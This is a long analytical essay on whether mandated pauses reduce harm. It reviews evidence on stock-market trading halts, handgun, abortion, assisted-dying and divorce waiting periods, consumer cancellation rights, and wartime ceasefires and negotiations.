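The Tokyo result isolates the effect of the pause itself, while the Nasdaq result also includes how traders acted because they expected a pause. Both studies could be right if expecting a pause makes trading more volatile and the pause itself calms it.

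The pauses also differed. A Tokyo pause usually comes at the morning opening, after a fairly small price move, so it delays trading instead of interrupting it. A Nasdaq pause interrupts trading after a much larger move and lasts five minutes even if buyers turn up in the first minute.

Kasahara and Yamada add that moves of that size happen mostly to small, thinly traded shares. This probably explains less than they suggest. Hautsch and Horvath required active trading, which tilted their sample of 195 pauses slightly towards large companies. In Tokyo, pauses worked better for thinly traded shares, cutting volatility by about 37%, compared with 27% for the rest.

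The Tokyo study is the better evidence about a short delay at the opening. For a halt in the middle of a violent fall, the Nasdaq study is closer to the case in question, even though its comparison is weaker. Tokyo's own results also give reason for caution about violent falls, because the benefit shrinks when conditions get worse. Converted into percentages, Kasahara and Yamada's estimates of how much a pause reduces volatility are:

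| Condition | When absent | When present |
|---|---|---|
| The share fell overnight | 37% | 24% |
| The share was among the most volatile tenth the day before | 33% | 23% |
| The whole market moved sharply overnight | 39% | 16% |

The likely reason is that pauses work by attracting people who will trade against the move, and fewer people want to buy a share that may keep falling. Kasahara and Yamada conclude that pauses help less in broad downturns, but their evidence is indirect. The last row of the table includes sharp market rises as well as sharp falls, and in a separate test, pauses were not significantly less effective on days when the market fell. They do establish that a pause helps less when the whole market is moving a lot, and less for a share that is falling, though it still helps somewhat in every row.

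An older study of Nasdaq suggests that giving dealers longer to post prices before trading resumes can help. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) examined halts that the exchange called around company news. Some shares reopened the same day, after dealers had five minutes to post prices. Others reopened the next morning, after dealers had longer to do so. Spreads and volatility rose sharply after the same-day reopenings, while after the overnight halts volatility rose much less and spreads hardly changed. Other factors may partly explain the difference, because the exchange did not choose at random which shares waited overnight, and the night also gave investors time to read the news.

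Hautsch and Horvath draw nearly the opposite lesson from their data and suggest that regulators could shorten the five-minute pause. The two views are compatible if the right length depends on what traders are waiting for. Traders may need hours to digest a company announcement but only a minute to find a buyer in an electronic market.

### Europe in 2016 and America in March 2020

The European study covers far more exchanges but has no comparison group. Guillaumie and colleagues recorded 8,896 halts on 20 exchanges between April and December 2016. After removing cases they could not measure cleanly, they compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it. Volatility was lower afterwards, and spreads were 0.8 basis points wider on average. In the first two minutes after a halt, spreads were 3.4 basis points wider and volatility was no lower.

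The fall in volatility after trading halts is weak evidence that halts work, because prices that are moving unusually fast tend to slow down anyway. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened without the halts.

The main results also leave out halts that followed one another within ten minutes, which are often the most serious cases. A separate analysis covers these halts on June 24, 2016, the day Europe's markets learned that Britain had voted to leave the European Union. When one halt followed another in the same share, spreads were on average 60 basis points narrower after the last halt than before the first, and volatility was lower. This is encouraging for a day of severe stress, but investors were also absorbing the news during those halts and would have calmed down somewhat without them.

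Guillaumie and colleagues also measured the part of each share's later price change that trading before the halt had not predicted. The reopening auction accounted for about 34% of it, compared with 12% for routine midday auctions. So the auctions that follow halts seem to help traders work out a price.

Two studies disagree about the minutes after trading resumed following America's four market-wide halts in March 2020. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a World Federation of Exchanges study, reports that returns stabilized, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design and finds that volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening. It also finds that trading volume increased and that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concludes that, on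 balance, the halts helped stabilize the market.

The immediate rise in volatility and spreads resembles the Nasdaq result for single shares. But a market-wide halt is even harder to judge, because it stops every share, leaving none on the same exchange for comparison. Most of the four halts also came so soon after the opening that there was little earlier trading to compare with. With four events in eight trading days, neither study can settle the question.

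### When only part of a market stops

Many European shares trade on several exchanges, typically a main one and some smaller ones. Guillaumie and colleagues studied what happened on the exchanges that stayed open when another one halted trading in the same share.

When the main exchange halted, trading on the smaller ones nearly dried up, even though they stayed open. The typical spread there rose from 40 basis points to 110, and traders canceled more than twice as many orders as they placed. Traders did not want to commit to a price until the main exchange had set one. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" halt. When a smaller exchange halted, the main one carried on almost normally and received 28% more orders. Trading therefore moved easily to the main exchange but not away from it.

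The same kind of dependence caused much more trouble in America on August 24, 2015. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares in the basket are worth and be able to trade them.

Share prices fell sharply at the opening that morning. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities these funds held from trading when the exchange opened, but the funds themselves did start trading. Without reliable prices for their holdings, the funds dropped quickly in price and set off the five-minute pauses for single securities. Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 were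 in 327 exchange-traded products, more than three each on average.

Some of these products seem to have traded at steep discounts to the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White told an advisory committee, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Investors who sold at those prices lost money to the buyers. The greater harm to the market as a whole was that, for part of the morning, the prices of some widely held funds were a poor indication of their value.

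Missing share prices do not explain everything, though, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though every share listed on Nasdaq opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. The SEC staff also examined the lack of a uniform approach among the exchanges, according to the summary in National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016). The delayed openings were one safeguard that plausibly set off many of the others, but they may also have prevented some harm in the shares themselves.

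### Calmer neighbors in London

Halting one security does not always disturb the rest. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, a Bank of England working paper, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) studied what happened to the roughly 600 shares that kept trading during 169 halts of single shares on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011. They compared these halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest in date and time of day.

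Brugler and colleagues had a good reason to study other shares instead of the halted one. A share that nearly reaches its limit but stays below it has, by definition, stopped moving so fast, so comparing it with a share that crossed the limit would make halts look harmful even if they did nothing. To demonstrate this, they tested an imaginary limit of 7%, which did not trigger halts in London. Shares that crossed it were significantly more volatile afterwards than shares that just missed it. Any study that compares halted shares with near misses in this way has the same problem.

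In the 15 minutes after a real halt, the other shares were about 7% less volatile than after a near-halt, and their spreads were about 1% narrower. Brugler and colleagues describe the fall in volatility as half a standard deviation, but they divide an effect measured in logarithms by a standard deviation that is not in logarithms. On a common scale, the effect is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

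It is also only just statistically significant. Other shares were already about 3% less volatile in the 15 minutes before a halt than in the 15 minutes before a near-halt. That difference could be chance, but if it was real, the halt accounts for only about half of the difference afterwards. The study is stronger evidence that London's halts did not spread volatility to other shares than that they reduced it.

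Brugler and colleagues warn that their result may not hold when the whole market is under stress, citing August 24, 2015 as an example. Traders use American index futures overnight to judge where shares will open. These futures can move by at most 5% in the overnight session, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. Some commentators thought that overnight halts in the futures worsened the later turmoil by leaving traders unsure where shares would open that morning.

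The London halts removed one volatile share out of hundreds, and traders could price the others without it. On August 24, investors lost many of the prices they needed to value everything else. The harm from a partial halt probably depends less on how many securities stop trading than on how many others investors need them to price.

An exchange can reduce this risk by stopping linked products together. Euronext, which runs several European exchanges, automatically halts a derivative when it halts the underlying share. But someone stuck with the share then also loses a way to insure against a further fall. Linked markets also have to restart together. In March 2020 the American rules stopped all the exchanges at once, but the difference-in-differences study of those halts found significant differences in when each exchange resumed trading.

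## Waiting-period laws and the harm that continues during the wait

Waiting-period laws make people wait for days or months, and some of them suffer during that time, whereas a 15-minute stock market halt mostly costs people money.

Some waiting-period laws delay a harmful act, such as a shooting. Others delay relief from a harm that has already begun, such as an unwanted pregnancy, a painful final illness or a violent marriage. A five-day wait does little harm to most handgun buyers, but it takes up half the remaining life of a patient with ten days to live. Delaying a harmful act can therefore reduce total harm even if few people change their minds, but delaying relief has to do much more good to be worthwhile, because everyone who does not change their mind keeps suffering until the wait ends.

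### Guns and homicide

American states with handgun waiting periods typically make buyers wait two to seven days to collect a gun, in the hope that any rage or despair will pass. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It uses difference-in-differences to compare states that adopted a wait with the rest, and finds that waits cut gun homicides by about 17%. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so people who would have used a gun do not seem to have switched to other weapons.

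States choose when to pass such laws, and a state that introduces a wait may also be changing how it polices its cities. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced waits on states that had not chosen them. Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025) traces the act to a 1981 attempt to kill President Reagan, which left his press secretary, James Brady, permanently disabled. From February 1994 to November 1998, the act imposed a five-day wait on handgun sales to allow time for a background check. Nineteen states had a wait only because of it. Luca and colleagues estimated a fall of about 17% for these years as well.

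The two figures match, but both are uncertain. The Brady Act introduced background checks along with the waits, often in the same states, so their effects are hard to separate. In the simplest calculation for those years, which ignores background checks, waits cut gun homicides by only about 10%, and that result could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the whole period has a margin of error that runs from about 2% to about 30%.

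Edwards and co-authors reached a different conclusion about homicide. They studied the years from 1990 to 2013 and found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides but do not prevent homicides, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham article *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*.

RAND, an American research organization, spent ten years weighing studies like these. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reports moderate evidence that waits reduce gun suicides and overall homicides. The final edition of its review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). The news site We Are The Mighty reports that the review still lists waiting periods among the few gun laws linked to reductions in suicides and some homicides. A "moderate" rating seems about right for suicide and perhaps a little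 generous for homicide, since the results depend heavily on how each team separates the effects of waits from those of background checks.

### Guns and suicide

More researchers agree about suicide, although their estimates vary. Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 7% to 11%, but the result disappears when they allow each state its own long-term trend. Edwards and co-authors found a substantial fall in gun suicides, with no matching rise in suicides by other methods.

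Arnold and Priestley (2025) used county death records from 1991 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary from ICPSR, an American data archive. The two figures are consistent, because guns account for roughly half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides should reduce the total by about 2.5% if nobody switches to another method.

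Arnold and Priestley also measured displacement. The laws had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from any state without a wait. Nearer the border, people could still get guns easily, and the laws saved fewer lives. According to the archive's summary, a national or regional rule would work better than a patchwork of state ones. For the same reason, averaging over all counties understates how much a wait would do if nobody could avoid it by driving to another state.

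*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate. It links county death records from 1959 to 2019 with the dates of state laws and finds that adopting a waiting period cut gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. It estimates that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year.

There are two reasons to doubt a figure this large. In the August 2025 version of the same paper, Hadah and Compta used a different statistical method and found a fall of about 7%, which was not statistically significant. The 2026 results for separate groups are also hard to reconcile with the total. They imply that white Americans had a gun suicide rate of about 39 per 100,000 before the laws, although the rate for everyone was about 8 and most Americans were white.

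In states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, as expected, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Faster access to guns is unlikely to have caused more deaths by hanging or poison, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states. Hadah and colleagues warn that the repeals and the adoptions happened in different places and periods. The direction of the effect on gun suicides is fairly well established, but Arnold and Priestley's 5% is a safer estimate than 12%.

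### Buyers who want protection

Some people buy a gun to protect themselves. A woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her may want one immediately, and a five-day waiting period leaves her without one during what may be the most dangerous week of her life.

There is very little evidence on how often this happens or how it ends. RAND's 2020 review describes the research on defensive gun use as far less robust than the research on deaths. To estimate the harm from waiting, researchers would have to know how many people wanted a gun for protection, how many of them came to harm during the wait, and how many of those a gun would have saved.

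The homicide figures set a rough limit on the problem. Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods reduce homicides of all kinds by about 13%. That total already includes anyone killed while waiting for a gun, so if the estimate is right, waits prevent more homicides than they allow by leaving people undefended. But homicide counts leave out victims who survive a beating or a rape, and people who spend the wait in fear.

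A waiting period almost never protects buyers who already own a gun. A collector with ten rifles at home is no safer for having to wait for a pistol, though the wait causes little inconvenience beyond a second trip to the shop.

### Abortion: one visit or two

A pregnancy continues during an abortion waiting period. American states with such a law require a woman to receive certain information and then wait, most often 24 hours, before the procedure. When the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in 1992, four of the justices who voted to uphold it called the delay "surely a small cost to impose". The Court had little evidence either way, because courts had struck down most earlier waits before anyone could study them.

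By 2020, 26 states enforced a waiting period before an abortion. Half let women receive the required information remotely, so that they needed only one trip to a clinic, and half required it in person, which meant two trips. *Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers, 2021) compared the effects of the two designs using state records of abortions and births from 1992 onwards.

Abortion waiting periods that required only one visit had little lasting effect. Those that required two raised the share of abortions that took place in the second trimester by 19.1%, reduced abortions among the state's residents by 8.9%, and increased births by 1.5%. If the entire drop in abortions had led to births, births would have risen by about 1.9%, so births seem to account for roughly three quarters of the drop. The rest could reflect miscarriages, abortions outside the medical system, or couples taking more care with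 contraception.

The 19.1% figure is the increase in the second-trimester share of a smaller total number of abortions. Of every 1,000 abortions that would take place without the law, about 116 would be in the second trimester. A two-visit rule prevents about 89 of the 1,000 but raises the number in the second trimester by eight to ten. The law therefore reduces abortion overall while increasing the number of later abortions, which even many opponents of abortion consider worse than early ones.

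Earlier studies of single states found effects in the same direction. Myers reports that three studies found that the share of abortions performed in the second trimester rose by 17% to 26%, and the abortion rate fell by 10% to 19%, after Mississippi began enforcing a two-visit rule in 1992. After Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait with two visits in 2015, the second-trimester share rose by 62%, but the evidence was too imprecise to show whether total abortions fell.

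### Reconsideration or burden

Myers argues that abortions fall because some women cannot manage the second trip, rather than because women use the time to reconsider. Women have the same time to think whether they visit the clinic once or twice, so if reflection were the cause, the number of visits should hardly matter.

Among women aged 15 to 29, a two-visit rule raised births by 2.3% in the quarter of counties nearest to an abortion provider and by 7.8% in the quarter farthest away. A long drive would make a second appointment harder to keep, but it is hard to see why it would make somebody more likely to change her mind.

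Myers also found that the two-visit rule raised births to young women by 4.5% in the poorest counties and by 1.6% in the least poor. If women were using the wait to reconsider, the increase should have been larger in richer counties, because birth rates tend to rise in good economic times, when a child is easier to afford. Myers cites an estimate by Lindo and Pineda-Torres that a day's delay under Tennessee's rule raised the cost of an abortion by $282. In surveys, more than half of women said that two-visit rules made an abortion more expensive and harder to arrange, because they had to miss more work or school and pay for extra travel and childcare.

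None of these tests is perfect. A conversation in person may persuade some women whom a phone call would not, which would also make the two-visit rule have a larger effect. Women who live far from a clinic may be less certain about abortion to begin with. Surveys give more direct evidence. About 90% of women are confident of their decision when they first call a clinic, and in a study of 500 women in Utah, fewer than 5% said that the counseling visit and the wait had made them less certain. The Utah study leaves out women who never reached the clinic, but its results make reconsideration an unlikely explanation for a fall of nearly 9%.

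Supporters of these laws may accept all this and still count the result as a benefit. Dennis Daugaard, then governor of South Dakota, described the aim of that state's law as reducing abortion by encouraging women to consider alternatives. To someone who believes that abortion kills a person, an extra birth is a life saved, whether the mother reconsidered or ran out of money for the second trip. Myers's evidence can't settle that disagreement. It does count against a more modest defense, that the wait helps women reach a decision they themselves prefer. (Her figures also describe an earlier legal period. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and several of the states with two-visit rules then banned most abortions.)

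### Assisted dying: what the Kaiser study counted

California allows terminally ill adults to obtain lethal drugs from a doctor and take them themselves. A patient has to ask a doctor twice, aloud. When the law took effect in 2016, the requests had to be at least 15 days apart. Since January 2022, the minimum has been 48 hours.

Campaigners for the shorter wait relied heavily on one statistic from a 2018 study by Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. Compassion & Choices' *Improvements to California End of Life Option Act Led to 47% Jump* cites the study as showing that 21% of the terminally ill adults who asked to use the law "died during the 15-day waiting period".

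Nguyen and colleagues followed 379 patients who inquired about aid-in-dying drugs between June 2016 and June 2017. CancerNetwork's *Terminal Cancer Patients in California Made Majority of Aid-In-Dying Drug Requests* reports that 21% died or became too ill to continue, 16% were ineligible, and 46% were eligible and made a first spoken request to an attending physician. The 21% therefore covers more than deaths during the 15-day wait. It includes people who were still alive but too sick to proceed, and it also seems to include people who never made a formal first request, so their 15 days had not begun. Some of them may have asked too late for any process to help, or lost time finding a doctor willing to take part.

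### How many people a wait excludes

A simple formula gives a better idea of what the wait itself does. Suppose that patients lose the chance to use the law at a constant daily rate λ. Then over a wait of *T* days,

*share lost* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

where exp is the exponential function. If half of the patients would die within 30 days, λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 30, or about 2.3% a day. A 15-day wait then excludes about 29% of them, and a two-day wait about 4.5%. The result depends heavily on how close to death people are when they ask:

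| Half of patients would die within | Lost in 15 days | Lost in 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 52% | 9.4% |
| 30 days | 29% | 4.5% |
| 90 days | 11% | 1.5% |
| 180 days | 6% | 0.8% |

The constant rate is a simplification, because a dying person's risk usually rises as the illness advances. The formula therefore probably overstates how many people a short wait excludes among those who ask early. But patients also lose the option when they can no longer swallow or make decisions, so λ should include those losses as well as deaths.

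The table also assumes that only the law delays the patient. Kaiser Permanente's patient guide, *California End of Life Option Act*, notes that the two requests are only part of the process. If examinations and paperwork take ten days anyway, and half of the patients die within 30 days, about 21% die before the tenth day under either rule. A 15-day wait then excludes another 9%, and a two-day wait excludes nobody else. Cutting the wait from 15 days to two would therefore keep about 9% of patients from losing the option, instead of the 25% or so that the table suggests.

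### After California shortened the wait

The California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026) covers 1,739 people who both began the process and received a prescription in 2025. Of these, 1,434 (82.5%) made their second request between 48 hours and 14 days after the first. All 1,434 would have had to wait longer under the pre-2022 rule, but the report gives no way to tell how many would have died first.

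Compassion & Choices attributes the 47% rise in use of the law in 2022 largely to the shorter wait. That is plausible, but some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because use also grows in years when the wait stays the same. Doctors wrote prescriptions for 1,591 people in 2024 (California Department of Public Health, *California End of Life Option Act 2024 Data Report*, 2025) and for 1,839 in 2025, a rise of about 16%.

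Patients who lose access to the drugs would not always have taken them. About a third of the Californians who have received a prescription since 2016 are not known to have died from taking the drugs. Of those who received one in 2025, 16.3% died of their illness or another cause. Some of these patients may have become too ill to take the drugs, and others may have wanted them mainly as reassurance. Patients who want reassurance still lose peace of mind in their last days if they die during the wait, but that loss is harder to count than a death.

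### The case for keeping a wait

Opponents of a shorter wait argue that it helps the very patients who are least able to decide. Colorado's legislature heard this argument in 2024, when it considered a bill to shorten the state's wait. Thomas Jensen, a physician who treats people with advanced liver disease and cancer, cited a study that tested 55 terminally ill cancer patients. It found impaired understanding in 44% and impaired reasoning in 85%, but their doctors thought only 36% were impaired. He also cited a study in which two thirds of patients had impaired decision-making in the last week of life. Jensen asked why campaigners did not focus on getting doctors and patients to talk earlier. Other opponents who wrote to the committee warned about untreated depression and pressure from relatives.

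These are serious concerns, but a wait addresses them only if someone uses the time to examine the patient. In Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since the 1990s, doctors referred two patients for psychiatric evaluation in 2025, while 637 received prescriptions, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). Jensen's evidence on impairment can also support a shorter wait. If people lose the ability to decide as death approaches, a 15-day delay moves the final request to a time when they are less able to make it, so a longer wait protects them only if it persuades them to start the process earlier.

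Oregon has chosen a compromise. It keeps its waiting periods, but since 2020 it has exempted patients who are likely to die within 15 days of their first request. In 2025, 193 people received an exemption, 30% of everyone who got a prescription. Among people who took the drugs, the median time from first request to death was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days for deaths between 1998 and 2023. (These figures can't supply λ for the formula, because the patients chose when to die.)

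The exemption prevents much of the harm caused by waiting while keeping the delay for people who have time to reconsider. But it depends on a doctor's forecast, which is sometimes wrong. Of the 400 people who died from the drugs in Oregon in 2025, 24 had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription, although the law requires a prognosis of six months or less. A patient expected to live three weeks may die after one, while still waiting for the drugs.

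### Divorce

Since January 1, 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. Both must then appear in person within the next 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses.

The Ministry of Civil Affairs counted about 1.06 million registered divorces in the last quarter of 2020 and about 296,000 in the first quarter of 2021. That comparison exaggerates the rule's effect, because many couples seem to have hurried to divorce before it began, and nobody who applied in early January could finish until February. Over the full year, registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to about 2.1 million in 2021, though the rush will have inflated the 2020 figure too. Court divorces, which the rule does not cover, rose by about 100,000, so couples switching to the courts account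 for only a small part of the fall.

The fall's effect on total harm is much less clear. Some couples will have made up, and others will have stayed married because one spouse could not get out. A violent husband who first agreed to a divorce can stop it by withdrawing within the 30 days. His wife can still sue, but a lawsuit usually takes longer and may require her to prove what happened at home.

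Evidence on violence is limited, both in China and in the American states that make couples live apart or wait for months. Police and hospital records miss much of the abuse that happens at home, and divorce statistics do not record why a couple stayed together. It is not even clear whether waiting periods increase or reduce violence. A longer marriage can mean more time with a violent partner, but leaving can provoke an attack, and a victim may be able to move out or get a protection order long before the divorce is final. The Chinese figures show that fewer couples divorced, but not whether the rule saved happy marriages or trapped many victims.

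### The right to cancel a purchase

Consumer law mostly avoids the harm of waiting by giving buyers a right to cancel. American federal rules give customers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and the European Union allows 14 days for most online purchases.

Buyers rarely cancel. To do so, they have to notice the mistake before the deadline, admit it to themselves, and deal with the seller again. Those who bought under pressure from a salesperson may be especially reluctant to face the seller again.

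The right to cancel can even make things worse if sellers use it to close the sale. Suppose 100 people in a town would buy an overpriced vacuum cleaner if they had no right to cancel. If the salesperson tells everyone they can send it back, 120 people buy one. If ten of them cancel, 110 people keep the overpriced vacuum cleaner instead of 100. The extra sales are an anticipation effect, because people take less care when they expect a second chance. The right protects buyers only if cancellations outnumber the extra sales.

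## Ceasefires, strikes and what opponents do with the time

A ceasefire differs from most waiting periods because it stops two opponents, and each can use the time against the other. Armies bring up ammunition, train recruits and dig in. If this makes later fighting longer or deadlier, the extra deaths count as harm from the pause. A ceasefire also stops the battles from which each side learns how strong the other is, which can make a peace deal harder to reach. But fewer people die while it holds, and food and medicine can get to places that the fighting had cut off.

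### How fighting leads to a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would have been better off accepting the final terms at the start. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) reviews the main explanations for why they fight instead. Either they disagree about who would win, or they can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

Suppose two armies dispute a province worth 100, and a war to the finish would cost each of them 10. The stronger army has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 60 by fighting on (70 minus 10) and will not accept less. If the weaker army knew its real chance was 30%, it would settle for anything above 20. But it believes its chance is 55%, so it holds out for 45. The two demands total 105, more than the province is worth. After losing several battles, the weaker army lowers its estimate to 35% and will accept 25. The demands now total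 85, so a deal is possible.

If outsiders impose a ceasefire before those battles, the weaker army keeps believing it has a 55% chance. The pause can also make earlier battles a poor guide to later ones. If the weaker army acquires artillery during the truce, neither side can be sure how the next battle would go, and they may have to fight again to find out. During Tokyo's trading pauses, traders learn from the new orders that keep arriving. Armies can learn something from spies and negotiations during a ceasefire, but they lose their best source of information, which is fighting.

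Trust is a problem even when both sides agree about who is stronger. Suppose that after a year-long ceasefire the two armies would be evenly matched. The army that is stronger today would then expect 40 from a war instead of 60. The weaker army can promise not to take advantage of its new strength, but nobody can force it to keep the promise, so the stronger one may prefer to keep fighting.

An army that has stopped fighting also has to worry about a surprise attack. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, an army that attacks while its opponent holds fire cannot collapse in that battle, but its opponent can. The threat of a long war in reply would deter such an attack, but that threat is hard to believe when both sides would rather settle quickly. The threat becomes more believable as the war destroys resources, because less is left to win by fighting on. This is one reason wars often end when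 both sides are close to exhaustion. By then, the fighting may have destroyed more than the prize was worth and left both sides worse off than when they began.

Most wars between states end in some kind of bargain. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 such wars between 1816 and 1991, and 67 of them ended before either side had won a total military victory.

### "Give War a Chance"

In *Give War a Chance* (1999), the American strategist Edward Luttwak argued that war brings peace when one side wins or when everyone is too exhausted to continue. In his view, a ceasefire interrupts both processes because it lets armies recover and rearm and protects the weaker side from the consequences of refusing to make concessions. He therefore wanted the United States to discourage outside intervention in small wars. He made an exception for the Cold War, when ceasefires lengthened many small wars but also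 kept the superpowers from being drawn into a nuclear war.

His main examples are the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 and the wars in Croatia and Bosnia in the 1990s. He thought the Arab-Israeli war might have ended within weeks if two United Nations ceasefires had not let the armies recuperate. In Croatia and Bosnia, each side used imposed ceasefires to recruit, train and equip more troops.

The argument needs more than a return to fighting after a truce. In a hypothetical war that kills 50 people a day and has 100 days left, a ten-day truce during which five people a day still die saves 450 lives over those ten days. If the armies then fight for the same 100 days, those deaths are only postponed, and the war kills 5,050 people instead of 5,000 because 50 died during the truce. A 1% chance that the truce turns into a lasting peace would offset those 50 deaths on average. But if a failed truce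 adds 20 days of fighting, as Luttwak's account implies it might, the chance of lasting peace has to be above 17.5% for the truce to reduce expected deaths. Counting the people whom aid convoys save from starvation would lower both percentages.

Luttwak had no estimate of either quantity, only cases in which armies rearmed and fought again. Bosnia, one of his examples, is awkward for his argument. He wrote that the Dayton accords of 1995 had left it split into three armed camps whose priority was to prepare for the next war. Bosnia is still divided, but its war has not resumed. The American diplomat Chester Crocker pointed to Chechnya, Sudan, Kashmir, Sri Lanka and Angola, where decades of fighting had not brought peace. Luttwak agreed, but replied that war cures itself only by using up the material and moral resources people need to keep fighting. That makes the theory hard to test, since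 its defenders can say of any long war that it has not yet used up enough of them.

### How civil wars end

In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), Monica Duffy Toft tested Luttwak's idea statistically. She identified 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007 and asked whether the way a war ended predicted whether it would resume. One type of ending, "ceasefire or stalemate", means the two sides stopped fighting without agreeing how to share power.

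| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that started again |
|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

Victories of either kind were followed by a new war in 12% of cases, compared with 31% for ceasefires, but this difference is based on very few wars. If ceasefires and victories were equally durable, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in ten. After controlling for each war's intensity, its death toll and whether it concerned identity or territory, Toft estimated that a ceasefire raised the chance of another war by about 20 percentage points compared with all other endings. That estimate is only weakly significant, and the evidence on victories and negotiated settlements is firmer.

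Toft's sample also leaves out most of the ceasefires that worry Luttwak. She counted a war as over only after at least five years without violence, so she treated a truce that collapsed in its third week as part of a continuing war. The 13 ceasefires in the table were therefore unusually successful.

Toft's figures on deaths also do not establish that stopping a war early leads to more deaths. Wars that ended in a settlement killed a larger share of the population than wars that ended in victory (1.7% against 0.9%), but the difference was borderline significant. Three other measures, including total deaths, showed no significant difference. Toft concludes that the evidence does not support the view that negotiated settlements save lives. But the wars that ended in settlements lasted an average of 173 months, compared with 66 for those that ended in victory. Armies that cannot beat each other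 fight for a long time and then negotiate, so the length of the war may explain both the deaths and the settlement.

She does not fully agree with Luttwak, either. His theory does not explain why rebel victories are so much more durable than government ones, and she recommends settlements that threaten punishment as well as offer benefits, rather than leaving wars alone.

### Talking to buy time

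Leaders have often suspected that an enemy who asks for talks is only playing for time. During the 1982 Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher told the BBC that Argentina could go on negotiating "on and on and on" while Britain's military options got worse. Min (2025), in *Words of War*, looked for this pattern in daily records of battles and negotiations from 92 conflicts between states from 1823 to 2003.

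There were about 30% fewer battles on days when the two sides were negotiating. The reduction was 43% when the warring states had arranged the talks themselves and only 6% when outsiders had. For the 143 rounds of talks that failed to end a war, Min compared the 60 days before each round with the 60 days after it. The balance of recent battles shifted, usually in favor of the country that had originally been attacked, and results moved closer to what one would have predicted from each side's population and industry. Randomly chosen periods, treated as if they were negotiations, showed no such shift.

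Min favors the explanation that an attacker starts the war mobilized and its victim does not, so a lull gives the victim time to catch up. Consistent with this, the first failed round of talks in a war had much larger effects than later rounds. Min calls the overall shift sizable, but he compares it with the variance of the battle measure. The usual comparison is with the standard deviation, and the shift is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly modest.

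Min's findings support the bargaining theory better than they support Luttwak. They show that a pause can change who is winning, but they don't show that it raises the number of deaths. If a country uses the lull to prepare and so avoids conquest, many people would not count that preparation as a harm. The findings are also about talks, and only 9% of the negotiations in Min's data took place alongside a ceasefire.

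Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* examines the length of wars more directly. In its model, each side suspects that the other might be fanatical and never give in. The longer a side holds out through damaging fighting, the stronger its opponent's suspicion grows, until eventually one side concedes. Holding out is easy during a pause, so both sides concede more slowly and the war lasts longer. The prospect of pauses also makes war more likely, because the weaker side has less to fear from starting one.

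He tests the model on an expanded version of Min's records and finds that a day of negotiation without major battles is followed by more fighting. Because wars that were going to be long may simply attract more talks, he then uses variation in a country's population and industry, which the armies cannot control. His estimates become many times larger. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the method, because a country with more people and factories can fight for longer whether or not anybody calls a pause. If so, the method wrongly attributes the effect of resources to pauses.

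### The two weeks before a ceasefire

Until recently, researchers had no full list of ceasefires to study. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) recorded 2,202 of them in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Sudan had the most, with 169, followed by India with 167, according to ETH Zurich's *Examining why parties in conflict cease fighting* (2022). In nearly 70% of cases, the parties gave progress towards peace as a main reason for stopping. About a fifth were short humanitarian pauses to deliver relief or recover the dead. Stated reasons are a poor guide to real ones, because an army that wants time to rearm has an incentive to say it wants peace.

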